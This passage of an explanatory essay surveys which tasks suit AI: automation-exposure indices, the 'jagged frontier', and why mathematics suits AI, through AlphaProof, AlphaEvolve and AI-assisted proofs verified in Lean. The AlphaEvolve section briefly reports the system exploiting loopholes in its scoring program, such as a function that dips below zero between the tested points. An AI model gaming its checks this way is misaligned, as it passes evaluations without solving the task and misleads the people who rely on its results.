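so a task with all tens scores 100 and a task with all ones scores 0. Among occupations, data entry keyers score highest, at about 76, followed by proofreaders and payroll clerks. Dishwashers and stonemasons are among the 47 occupations that score zero. The digital tasks average only 52, which shows how much the raters think digital form leaves undecided.

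Because the index weights its eight properties equally, a task rated 1 for verification and 10 for everything else would score 87.5, higher than any occupation in the index, even though nobody could tell whether an attempt at it had succeeded. A task rated 1 only for simulability would get the same score, though Tomei and Klein Teeselink call simulability a prerequisite and say that training is impractical without it. Averaging also hid such prerequisites in the ratings that Brynjolfsson and colleagues published in 2018. Tasks with such uneven ratings are probably rare, because the ratings tend to rise and fall together, and one common factor accounts for 69 percent of their variation. This also makes it hard to tell from the index which property matters most.

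Tomei and Klein Teeselink compare their index with a widely used one by Eloundou and colleagues (2024), which rates whether a language model could halve the time a task takes without lowering its quality. Across all tasks, the two indices have a correlation of 0.912, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Leaving out the physical tasks lowers the correlation to 0.379. When the older index uses human ratings, leaving them out lowers it from 0.854 to −0.102.

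The indices agree mainly that AI will have trouble with physical work, and much less about which digital tasks are most exposed. Editors, physicists and biochemists rank high on the older index because a language model can save them time, but low on the new one because their results are hard to check or simulate. Power plant operators rank low on the older index because they do little writing, but high on the new one because instruments give them immediate feedback.

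Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, starts from Moravec's paradox. Three language models rated over 19,000 tasks from 0 to 2 on four factors:

- **Performance variance.** How much people differ in their ability at the task. On the evolutionary explanation of the paradox, people differ more at skills that evolved late, such as mathematics, and these should be easier for AI.
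- **Data abundance.** How much digital training data exists.
- **Tacit knowledge.** How much the task depends on experience that people find hard to put into words.
- **Algorithmic gap.** Whether the human brain has a built-in advantage, as it does in controlling movement.

Schaal averages the four with equal weights. Management, STEM and science jobs rank as the most exposed, and maintenance, agriculture and construction jobs as the least. Some results reflect the raters' limits. For example, pharmacy technicians are among the five most exposed occupations, apparently because one of the models rated nearly every job with "technician" in its name as highly exposed.

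The two indices rate senior managers differently. Schaal's index gives management the highest exposure, while the reinforcement learning index ranks chief executives low because their work is hard to simulate and people can't easily agree on whether it was done well. If AI masters strategic planning before power plant monitoring, that would favour Schaal's factors over ease of training.

Nobody has yet tested either index in this way. Schaal compares his scores with other indices and with wages, and says that only time will tell how long the index stays useful. Tomei and Klein Teeselink leave validation against real adoption for later. When they had two other language models repeat the ratings, the occupation scores correlated at about 0.97. The ratings therefore don't depend much on which model produces them, but language models trained on similar text could easily share the same mistakes.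 Schaal cites a correlation of more than 0.7 between the older index's scores and how people use Microsoft's Copilot, which gives that index some support from behaviour, although people can use AI for a task that it hasn't mastered.

### Will the jagged frontier last?

The phrase "jagged frontier", which describes AI's uneven abilities, comes from a study co-written by Ethan Mollick. Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* gives an example from 2024, when models that could answer about half the questions on a PhD-level science test struggled to determine whether two drawn lines crossed once or twice.

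Toner, who works on AI policy at Georgetown University, thinks that AI will keep improving but may stay jagged. She gives four reasons, and three of them apply to fully digital work:

- Some tasks are much easier to verify than others, so reinforcement learning works better on them.
- Some tasks come with their context in writing. A programmer can paste code into a model, but a colleague of Toner's who manages research grants has to know which guidance is out of date and whom to ask for an exception.
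- Some tasks involve opponents. Nobody tries to sabotage a scientist's private assistant, but hackers will try to trick an agent on the open web.

Her remaining reason is the difference between cognitive and physical work. The point about opponents is useful because the earlier criteria mostly ignore them. For example, two customer service systems could handle identical digital requests, but only the one that serves the public would have to cope with people trying to fool it.

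Some people reply that developers will eventually build a "drop-in remote worker", an AI system that can do everything a human does remotely, and that the gaps will then disappear. Others reply that AI will take over AI research and repair its own weaknesses. Toner says that these people might be right, but thinks the order in which abilities arrive will matter a great deal in the meantime. The second reply also depends on AI overcoming its uneven performance in research, where the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' two cases fell short.

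In its paper, the ARC Prize Foundation calls "jagged intelligence" an imprecise description, because models are good at what their training covers and the pattern is less mysterious than it looks. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that human intelligence is specialized too. Even the world's best chess player is poor at chess by a computer's standards. They also argue that a system with limited resources will do better by concentrating them on some tasks than by spreading them over all tasks. On that view, we should expect some unevenness in any useful system. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are some evidence against this view, since a general-purpose model closed a conspicuous gap within six months.

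Part of this dispute depends on what people measure. Suppose AI has a time horizon of 100 minutes in programming and 2 minutes in computer use, and both double every four months. After two years, the horizons would be about 107 hours and about 2 hours. AI could then do many ordinary computer tasks, so the gap would seem to be closing to someone who counted those tasks, even though the programming horizon would still be 50 times longer. METR found similar growth rates across fields, which is consistent with this example, but its data cover only a few fields and the trends may not continue.

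### The selection problem

Most of these comparisons share the weakness of Wei's evidence, because people usually build benchmarks from tasks they can score. Such benchmarks can't fairly test whether AI improves fastest at scorable tasks. If AI improved as quickly at running a school as at fixing software, we would still have far more measurements of its progress on software. METR made this point about its own comparison in 2025, and added that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that the benchmarks mostly leave out.

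A second kind of selection works in the opposite direction at first. Designers look for tasks that current models fail, because a benchmark that every model passes is useless. The ARC Prize Foundation does this openly and builds a new test when AI catches up with the old one. Scores on a new benchmark therefore tend to start very low, and they then rise quickly if the designers chose something that AI was about to learn. ARC-AGI-3 scores started very low and rose quickly within six months, but we can't infer much about an average digital task from either fact.

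Human judges help with the first kind of selection, because they can score work that a program can't. But they are slow and expensive, which is why the study by Kirgis and colleagues covers two papers while METR can run about a thousand attempts for one model. So there is the least evidence about the tasks that matter most in choosing between the criteria. A fairer test would use tasks drawn at random from a list of what people do at work, like the one behind the two indices, with paid experts judging the results, even on tasks that nobody would have picked for a benchmark.

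## Why is mathematics thought to suit AI especially well?

Many AI researchers expect mathematics to be the first subject in which AI far surpasses people. Three prize-winning computer scientists, Sanjeev Arora, David Silver and Richard Sutton, made this prediction to an audience of young mathematicians in 2025, according to the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Mathematicians’ New Best Friend?*. People who expect this usually point to advantages besides the fact that mathematics consists of symbols, since essays and Tlingit translations do too.

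### Five advantages

The objects of mathematics are symbolic. A written proof is the finished product, whereas a photograph of a haircut is only a record of one. Even infinite objects cause little trouble, because a computer can store the definition of a prime number without storing every prime. Yang, Poesia and colleagues write in their December 2024 position paper, *Formal Mathematical Reasoning*, that a single standard system of logic and set theory can express almost all mathematics.

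Programs can check formal proofs, which matters most in advanced work, where there are often no answer keys. Yang and colleagues point out that almost all the problems in one American school competition have numerical answers, while none of the Millennium Prize Problems does. Human checking can be very slow. The mathematician Michael Harris recounts in Boston Review that the referees of Thomas Hales's 1998 proof about the densest way to stack spheres gave up exhausted after years of work. Hales then led an eleven-year project in which people translated the proof into a form that a program could check.

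Mathematics also needs no laboratory. A computer can try a step in a proof and go back if it fails, without spoiling a sample or waiting for cells to grow. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) notes that complex biology, clinical medicine and social science often lack cheap, clear and low-noise ways to evaluate a result.

A program can easily produce new statements to prove or disprove by changing a number in a known theorem or dropping one of its assumptions. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and He, 2024) describes AlphaGeometry, a system trained on millions of synthetic examples because so few formal geometry proofs existed. Most of the statements a program could generate are dull, though, so generating a large number of them isn't enough.

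Finally, mathematics has a written record going back thousands of years. Yang and colleagues describe NuminaMath, a model that won a prize in July 2024 by solving 29 of 50 unseen school-level problems. Its developers had built a collection of 860,000 problems and solutions. But most of the written record is in prose, and there is much less of it at research level, where new problems don't yet have written solutions.

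| Advantage | Mathematics | Go | Programming | Experimental biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic objects | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only the records; the cells are physical |
| Machine checking | Complete for a formal proof of a given statement | Complete: the rules decide who won | Usually partial, because tests miss faults | Rare |
| No laboratory | Yes | Yes | Mostly, though some software needs real users or machines | No |
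| Unlimited new problems | Yes, though many are dull | Every game brings new positions | Yes, but each needs tests | Questions are cheap, answers expensive |
| Large written record | Yes in prose, much less in formal language | Yes, though programs can learn without it | Yes | Yes, but results can be noisy |

Other fields have some or all of these advantages, but mathematics is unusual in combining a very wide range of problems with solutions that can be checked completely. Go has all the same advantages, but it is only one game. Programming covers a huge range of tasks, but most programs have only tests to check them, and tests can be badly wrong.

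Mathematics and programming are also less separate than they appear in the table. In Lean, a proof is a kind of program, and checking it resembles the routine check that a program never tries to add a number to a name. A commenter on Jacob Hilton's essay *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* argued that a superhuman mathematician would therefore almost by definition be a superhuman programmer. This is plausible for programs with an exact specification, such as a sorting program, which must return the same items in order. But a customer who wants an app to be pleasant to use can't state that requirement precisely enough for anyone to prove that the app meets it.

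### AlphaProof: practice with a perfect checker

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind (2024) announced in July 2024, used all five advantages. Its design follows AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that mastered Go and chess by playing against itself. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) explains how AlphaProof works.

AlphaProof treats proving a theorem as a single-player game. The position is the available facts and remaining goals that Lean displays at that point in the proof. A move is a tactic, such as `rw`. Each tactic subtracts one point, so shorter proofs score better. Some tactics split a goal into parts that all need proof. If one part needs three more tactics and another needs seven, the position counts as seven steps from the end, not ten. This encourages AlphaProof to split problems into parts of similar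 difficulty.

At each position, a neural network with 3 billion adjustable numbers suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain. A search program then chooses which tactic to explore. In slightly simplified form, it picks the one with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (n + 1)

Q is higher when fewer steps seem to remain, and P is how highly the network rates the tactic. N is the number of times the search has explored any tactic from this position, n is the number of times it has explored this tactic, and c sets the weight of the second term.

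Suppose the search has explored one tactic 15 times and another once, so N is 16. Let c be 1 and P be 0.5 for both. If the first tactic has a Q of 0.8, its total is 0.8 + 0.5 × 4/16, or 0.925. If the second has a Q of 0.7, its total is 0.7 + 0.5 × 4/2, or 1.7. The search therefore tries the second tactic next, even though it looks slightly worse. The bonus added to a tactic's Q shrinks with every visit, so the search soon stops choosing a tactic that keeps looking poor. AlphaProof can return to any earlier position, whereas a Go player has to commit to a move.

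The network learned in three stages:

1. Pretraining on about 300 billion fragments of code and mathematical text.
2. Imitation of about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib, Lean's main library.
3. Reinforcement learning on about 80 million formal problems.

People had formalized far too few problems for that much practice, so the team turned to autoformalization. Experts translated about 2,500 problems into Lean by hand, and the team used these to train a version of Google's Gemini model as a translator. To get more training examples, they had it translate problems that already had a correct translation. A small version of AlphaProof then tried to prove that the two translations were equivalent, and the team kept the new ones when it succeeded. The translator eventually turned about 1 million prose problems into 80 million formal ones, partly by translating each problem several times.

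Many of these translations were wrong. On 50 Olympiad problems, the translator was right only 60 percent of the time. These errors matter surprisingly little when the translations are used for practice. Suppose the original statement is that every prime number greater than 2 is odd, and the translation omits "greater than 2". The new statement is false, but disproving it is still a valid exercise, and Lean can check the disproof. A bad translation does much more harm when somebody wants to know whether the original theorem is true. The Topos Institute (2026) lists "Is the formalization the same?" as the first of four challenges for large-scale autoformalization.

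During practice, a program called the matchmaker assigned problems and chose at random whether AlphaProof should try to prove or disprove each one. It favoured new problems and ones AlphaProof solved only some of the time. This fits the calculation by Bay and Yearick that a model learns most from problems it gets right about half the time. Unlike GRPO, AlphaProof's training discarded failed attempts and used every proof or disproof that Lean accepted as an example to imitate.

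This practice took about 80,000 TPU-days, where a TPU-day is a day's work by one of Google's AI chips. Inventing a single problem may take almost no computing, but the translation, which produced tens of millions of reasonably varied and relevant ones, took about 100,000 TPU-days, more than any other part of the project.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof does extra training specific to each problem. Gemini and other programs write hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, including simpler cases, generalizations and possible intermediate results. If the problem is a claim about all whole numbers, for example, one variant might cover only the even ones. AlphaProof trains on the variants while repeatedly attempting the original problem.

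Hubert and colleagues tested the system on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, leaving out geometry, and from the Putnam, an American undergraduate competition:

| Average computing per problem | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days, with variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
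| 500 TPU-days, with variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The largest budget is 360,000 times the smallest, yet it only about doubled the number of problems solved. A perfect checker makes it possible to keep searching, but the search can still take a great deal of computation.

The results also varied greatly by subject. With practice on variants, AlphaProof solved 75.7 percent of the Olympiad problems in number theory and 72.6 percent in algebra, but only 20.3 percent in combinatorics, which deals with counting and arranging things. All three subjects use the same formal language and checker, so these can't explain the difference, but the quality of the practice material might. In a small test on Olympiad problems, the translator got 81.3 percent of algebra problems right but only 33.3 percent of combinatorics problems.

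At the 2024 Olympiad, experts translated the five problems outside geometry into Lean by hand. Several of them asked for an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini proposed hundreds of candidate answers and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. AlphaProof then proved three of the five, including one that only five human contestants solved, but failed on both combinatorics problems. Each proof took two to three days, whereas contestants get nine hours for all six problems. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system, solved the geometry problem, and the combined score of 28 out of 42 was equivalent to a silver medal, one point short of gold.

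AI systems have since gone well beyond this. They solved more than half of ten research-level problems in the first round of First Proof in February 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

### AlphaEvolve: guessing and scoring

AlphaProof needs a statement to prove. AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, needs a number to improve. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop of guessing and checking:

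1. The user describes the problem and supplies a simple starting program and a program that scores solutions.
2. A language model reads some earlier programs, along with their scores, and proposes changes.
3. A computer runs the changed program, and the scoring program rates the result.
4. Promising programs join the collection that the language model draws on in later rounds.

The collection of programs improves, but the language model itself doesn't learn, so this is the single-problem search that Kim contrasts with training.

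One mathematical problem that suits AI is to join 50 points with as many lines as possible without creating a triangle or a loop of four lines. A program can score each answer by counting the lines and subtracting a penalty for each forbidden shape. The obvious method is to add or remove one line at a time and keep any change that helps. The AI system AlphaEvolve instead changes programs that draw the lines. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains that many of the best mathematical objects, including the best answer to this problem, have a neat structure that a short program can describe. Searching among programs therefore helps avoid the countless mediocre answers that lack such structure.

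For harder problems, AlphaEvolve changes programs that search for solutions themselves, each within a fixed time such as 100 seconds. One slow reply from the language model can then produce a program that quickly makes millions of guesses.

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75 percent of them and beat it on about 20 percent. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous record, which had stood for 56 years. Georgiev and colleagues, including Tao, later tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several.

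AlphaEvolve depends heavily on the scoring program. One problem is to find cylinders that all touch one another. A program that counts the touching pairs gives no credit for a near miss, and the researchers got better results faster with a score based on the distances between cylinders. Wei calls this advantage continuous reward. The system also found loopholes. For example, if a function must be positive everywhere but the scoring program tests it only at selected points, a solution can dip below zero between them.

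Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to prepare a problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scores that led it to valid solutions. Both accounts can be true, because a user can write a first scoring program in an afternoon and then discover its flaws from the results.

Even a perfect score often settles only half of a question. One of the 67 problems concerns a constant that measures how much any function of a certain kind must overlap with a reversed and shifted copy of itself. Mathematicians knew that the constant lay between 1.28 and 1.50992. AlphaEvolve can try to lower the upper limit by searching for a single function with less overlap, but raising the lower limit requires a proof that covers every function of that kind.

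In one case, AlphaEvolve found a construction for a three-dimensional problem, a Gemini system called Deep Think proved in prose that it worked, and AlphaProof translated that proof into Lean. The four-dimensional proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, so people had to check it by hand. Machine checking is available in principle for almost all mathematics, but in practice it also depends on what the formal library already contains.

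Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions already within reach of current mathematics, but is probably the wrong tool where progress needs deep new insight. Buzzard (2025), in *Mathematical Reasoning and the Computer*, writes that earlier search methods may work only where people can compute things and compile tables, so they may not help with abstract objects such as perfectoid spaces, which number theorists study. He says that proof assistants, by contrast, seem usable across all of pure mathematics.

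### The case for a superhuman mathematician

In 2019 Christian Szegedy, then a researcher at Google, predicted that a superhuman AI mathematician would emerge by 2029. He now works on autoformalization, and in TWIML AI's *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy* (2025) he contrasts the error-prone reasoning of language models with formal reasoning that a machine can verify. Autoformalization could turn the enormous body of mathematics written in prose into formal training material for AI, as AlphaProof's designers did on a limited scale.

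Szegedy's forecast now looks less far-fetched. In February 2025, Buzzard called the idea of machines proving interesting deep conjectures by themselves "science fiction". In July 2026, after Levent Alpöge used an AI model to find a counterexample to a well-known conjecture in algebra, Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that the result was "very exciting" and showed that language models might eventually become what Szegedy had predicted.

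Yang and colleagues argue that formal systems solve two problems that training on prose does not. Advanced mathematics has few worked solutions to train on, and a language model's proof can look convincing while containing a false step. A proof assistant detects the false step, and the results of its checks can be used for training in place of some of the missing solutions. This is still a good argument for formal checking, but their claim that models working in prose had mostly succeeded only at school-level mathematics was soon out of date.

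In his remark about digitizing mathematics, which Johndrow quotes, Avigad also compares proof assistants to word processors. The comparison is helpful because both let people store, share and reuse what they write. If anything, it understates what Lean does, since Lean also checks whether a proof is correct, while a word processor doesn't check whether a sentence is true.

Hilton thinks AI could become vastly superhuman at mathematics in the late 2020s or early 2030s while still doing worse than people at most office jobs. By "vastly superhuman" he means that within hours it could formally prove or disprove any statement that a human mathematician could settle within about ten years. He argues that developers would have to check solutions no human could have produced, so a fixed set of human answers isn't enough. They would need a program that generates varied problems of gradually increasing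 difficulty and a reliable way to translate between prose and formal mathematics, both of which he considers achievable.

Commenters on his essay raised two good objections. One thought that AI might learn to check prose proofs reliably, as human mathematicians do, which would make formal translation unnecessary. The forecast could still hold in that case, but the claim that mathematics suits AI because of formal language would be weaker. Another said that some mathematicians think the main bottleneck is deciding what to prove, for which there is no comparable checker. Arora told the Heidelberg forum that he expects AI to be good at making conjectures too. The mathematician Yang-Hui He replied that, by his own strict standard, no AI-assisted conjecture of the previous decade had been fully automatic, understandable to people and hard enough to interest them.

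Tao's argument is about using AI rather than training it. In The Decoder's *Terence Tao argues AI could bring division of labor to math*, he says that the amount of automation people can usefully adopt is "roughly proportionate to how stringent your verification is". Lean checks proofs strictly, so a mathematician can tolerate many failed ones, but a doctor has no comparably strict check on an AI system that chooses treatments. Tao also warns that automating only some parts of research can make things worse. Untested ideas pile up if an AI system produces strategies faster than anyone can test them.

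### If AI can master Go, can it master mathematics?

Harris reports that an argument along these lines has been circulating among mathematicians: AI solved Go, Go is a game, mathematics is also a game, so AI will solve mathematics. *The Future of Mathematics* (Miller, 2026) reports a similar argument from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who calls mathematics a closed system with strict rules, like chess and Go, and expects AI to surpass people at it within a decade.

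Harris doubts that mathematics is a game, but he shows that the argument fails even if it is. The argument doesn't establish that AI can do in every game what it can do in one. By the same reasoning, a child who has mastered noughts and crosses would master chess, since both are games.

The word "solve" is also ambiguous. AlphaZero plays Go better than people do, but nobody has worked out the result of perfect play on a full-sized board. If solving mathematics means settling every statement, Turing's and Gödel's results rule it out. The argument could work only if "solve" means outperforming human mathematicians.

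The argument would be valid if it assumed that AI can master every game, but there is no good reason to believe that. A more plausible premise would cover only games with the features that let AI master Go: exact rules, an automatic verdict and plenty of practice at the right level. Defenders of the argument would then need to show that mathematics has those features too.

Proving a given statement in Lean has exact rules, and a computer can check the result, but practice is harder to arrange than in a board game. AlphaZero plays against itself, so its opponent improves as it does, and each finished game gives it a result to learn from. All its games also begin from the same position. Hubert and colleagues point out that theorem proving has no single starting position that leads to all the others, which is why they needed 80 million separate problems. When AlphaProof fails to prove or disprove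 a hard statement, it has no successful attempt to learn from.

AlphaProof is still the best evidence for the repaired argument, because a method developed for board games worked on Olympiad algebra and number theory. It worked much less well on combinatorics, even though combinatorics has the same rules and checker. So the premise would need a fuller account of what counts as suitable practice, and nobody can yet give one for research mathematics.

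Mathematics also offers far more possibilities than any board game. A Go board has 361 points, each empty, black or white, so there are at most 3³⁶¹, or about 10¹⁷², arrangements, and a player never has more than 361 points to choose from. Yang and colleagues note that mathematics has infinitely many configurations and moves.

An old theorem, that for every whole number n there is a prime larger than n, shows what this means in practice. One way to begin the proof in Lean is

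```
let p := minFac (n ! + 1)
```

Here n! is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to n, and the tactic defines p as the smallest factor of n! + 1 greater than 1. That factor must be prime. It must also be larger than n, because every number from 2 to n divides n! exactly and so leaves a remainder of 1 when it divides n! + 1. The rest of the proof is easy, but n! + 1 appears nowhere in the theorem, so the prover has to come up with it out of infinitely many possible expressions.

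Hinton is right that the rules can stay fixed. Lean's kernel applies the same rules of inference however many theorems people add to the library. But mathematicians also add definitions, and each one creates new objects to ask questions about, as if Go players could extend the board and invent new kinds of stone. Hubert and colleagues say that competition problems draw on a known, fixed set of concepts, and that research would require AI to keep expanding it. Lean can check that a new definition makes sense formally, but a system in training can't learn from that check whether the definition is worth having.

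## Did formal proof produce AI's results in mathematics?

AlphaProof trained on problems for which Lean checked its proofs, so formal proof helped to produce its results. Most of the famous AI results since then have come from language models that reason largely in prose. Lean did check several of them, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge announced in November 2026, but public accounts mostly describe Lean as confirming arguments that a model had already found. Lean may also have helped to train these models, but their developers haven't said.

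### From the Olympiad to open problems

In July 2025, a year after AlphaProof's silver medal, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each company's system solved five of the six problems, for 35 points out of 42. The systems read the problems and wrote their proofs in prose, within the contestants' time limit. The Olympiad's coordinators marked Google DeepMind's proofs, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's.

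The 2025 systems scored higher than AlphaProof in much less time, without its perfect checker. A model can therefore find proofs at this level without a formal checker.

First Proof's second batch, in which AI systems solved most of the problems, also relied on human referees. FrontierMath, a set of problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians, doesn't require proofs. Each problem has a definite answer, such as a number, which a program checks against a stored answer. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the 43 problems of Tier 4, the hardest level, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

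According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, AI's first success with a fairly well-known open problem came on 20 May 2026, when OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the unit distance conjecture of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The four corners of a unit square form four such pairs, while the four corners of two unit equilateral triangles that share a side form five. Erdős conjectured that the largest possible number grows only slightly faster than n. Because this is a claim about growth, the counterexample has to be a method for constructing ever larger arrangements, with a proof that they contain too many pairs.

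The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that Alpöge reported in July was easier to check. The conjecture says that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches areas near each point, is the same nonzero number everywhere. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has determinant 1 everywhere, and its inverse sends (x, y) to (x − y², y). One map that has a constant nonzero determinant but sends two different points to the same place is enough to refute the conjecture. Ordinary algebra software can confirm both the determinant and where the two points go, so a proof assistant adds little.

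Some researchers did use Lean throughout the work. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) describes a basic agent in which a language model writes a proof attempt, Lean checks it and the model tries again. It repeated the researchers' earlier successes on problems posed by Erdős, but cost more than their other design on the hardest problems.

### Navier–Stokes

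The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made them the subject of one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. The question was whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must always keep moving smoothly. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that it doesn't have to. Under a smooth outside force, a fluid that starts at rest can form a shrinking vortex whose speed grows without limit in a finite time.

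OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how this happened:

1. On 1 September, researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They set a new internal model to work on all the open ones, asking some groups of agents for a proof and others for a disproof.
2. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to settle a similar question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, a fluid's internal friction.
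3. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to others.
4. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the start, a group of roughly 10,000 agents completed the proof.
5. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model, spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and verifying it.

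So the complete formal proof came after the argument, and a different model wrote it. The agents could run code, so they could have earlier tested intermediate steps in Lean, but OpenAI doesn't say whether they did.

People chose the problem, steered the agents and decided which ideas to share, and they may also have contributed less directly. Scientific American reports that Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked with Alpöge for about a year on an approach by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. With the help of language models, Buckmaster and Alpöge proved on 15 August that the Euler equations can break down under an outside force, and verified the proof in Lean. OpenAI later learned that the rumours were about them.

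Buckmaster publicly asked whether private drafts that he and Alpöge had stored in Codex had played a part, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery*. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before its release. The company considers it unlikely that anonymized data from their use of its products helped improve its models, but can't rule it out.

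Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. Human checking was slower, and later in September mathematicians told NPR, in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), that they believed the 166-page proof but found it very hard to read. The physicist Gregory Eyink told Science News, in *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*, that he didn't think anyone had completely verified it by hand. On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution of their own.

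### October's manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Understanding AI counts 706 significant results and says that mathematicians call the event "The Drop". Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors. Referees can't carefully read hundreds of new papers at once, so for now how far anyone can trust a result depends largely on whether it has a Lean proof.

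### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that the zeta function, a function of complex numbers, equals zero only at the negative even integers and at numbers whose real part is 1/2. If this conjecture, called the Riemann hypothesis, is true, the prime numbers are spread out about as evenly as mathematicians could hope.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but had improved a related result. Mathematicians had previously proved that at least 41.6 percent of the relevant zeros satisfy the hypothesis, and Claude raised that figure to 67.2 percent. Two mathematicians at Anthropic validated the paper, and Claude also wrote a formal proof of the result.

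On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the whole hypothesis. He published about 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account of how they did it. Alpöge wanted to combine two ideas that had worked together in a much simpler setting, and he steered the project to a similar situation for the real problem. Claude then made a series of advances that left him "in awe". One was a suggestion for how many theta lifts to use in a row. A theta lift turns one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Near the end, Alpöge wrote, "Claude far outpaced me".

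The check took about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains why they have "full confidence" in the proof:

- The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it.
- Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors and got the same exported proof.
- Two independent tools confirmed that his theorem is exactly Mathlib's statement.
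- Lean's official kernel and several other checkers accepted the exported proof. They worked from a plain record of it, so malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere.

These checks address the danger Klowden and Tao described, that a system might prove a formal statement that doesn't mean what people think it means. Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* described Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis in March 2025, twenty months before the proof, so nobody had tailored the statement to fit Alpöge's argument.

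The volunteers and developers of the two communities issued the certificate, and the Lean Focused Research Organization, the non-profit that develops Lean, endorsed it. News reports often wrongly credit the check to the organization. The certificate covers the classical hypothesis. Alpöge also claims the generalized version, which covers a larger family of functions.

The Chinese business site 虎嗅网, in *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026), noted that Claude had written one of the checkers, con-leche, and that some further tests were still running on 22 November. Although the same AI system also wrote the proof being checked, con-leche comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false one, and third parties wrote other checkers in different programming languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug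 in one checker is unlikely to appear in another.

By early December, the Clay Mathematics Institute hadn't decided whether to award the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules dated from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathematicians also have another proof to consider, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI, but he says it is far from ready. Datta reports in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (2026) that one team has compressed the Lean proof to some 76,000 lines, which would mean the original was more than 200 times longer than necessary.

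### What did the formal checker do?

A formal checker can contribute to a result in three ways, or not at all. It can be a *training signal*, when its verdicts shape the model before anyone poses the problem. It can be a *search guide*, when it rejects bad steps during the work and the system tries others. It can also provide a *final certificate* by confirming the finished proof.

| Result | Training signal | Search guide | Final certificate |
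|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof at the 2024 Olympiad | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Olympiad gold, 2025 | Not disclosed | No | No, people marked the proofs |
| First Proof, second batch | Not disclosed | Not known | No, referees judged the solutions |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Not disclosed | Not known | No, a program compared answers |
| Erdős problems, basic agent | Not known | Yes | Yes |
| Navier–Stokes | Not disclosed | Not known | Yes |
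| Riemann hypothesis | Not disclosed | Not known, but plausible | Yes |

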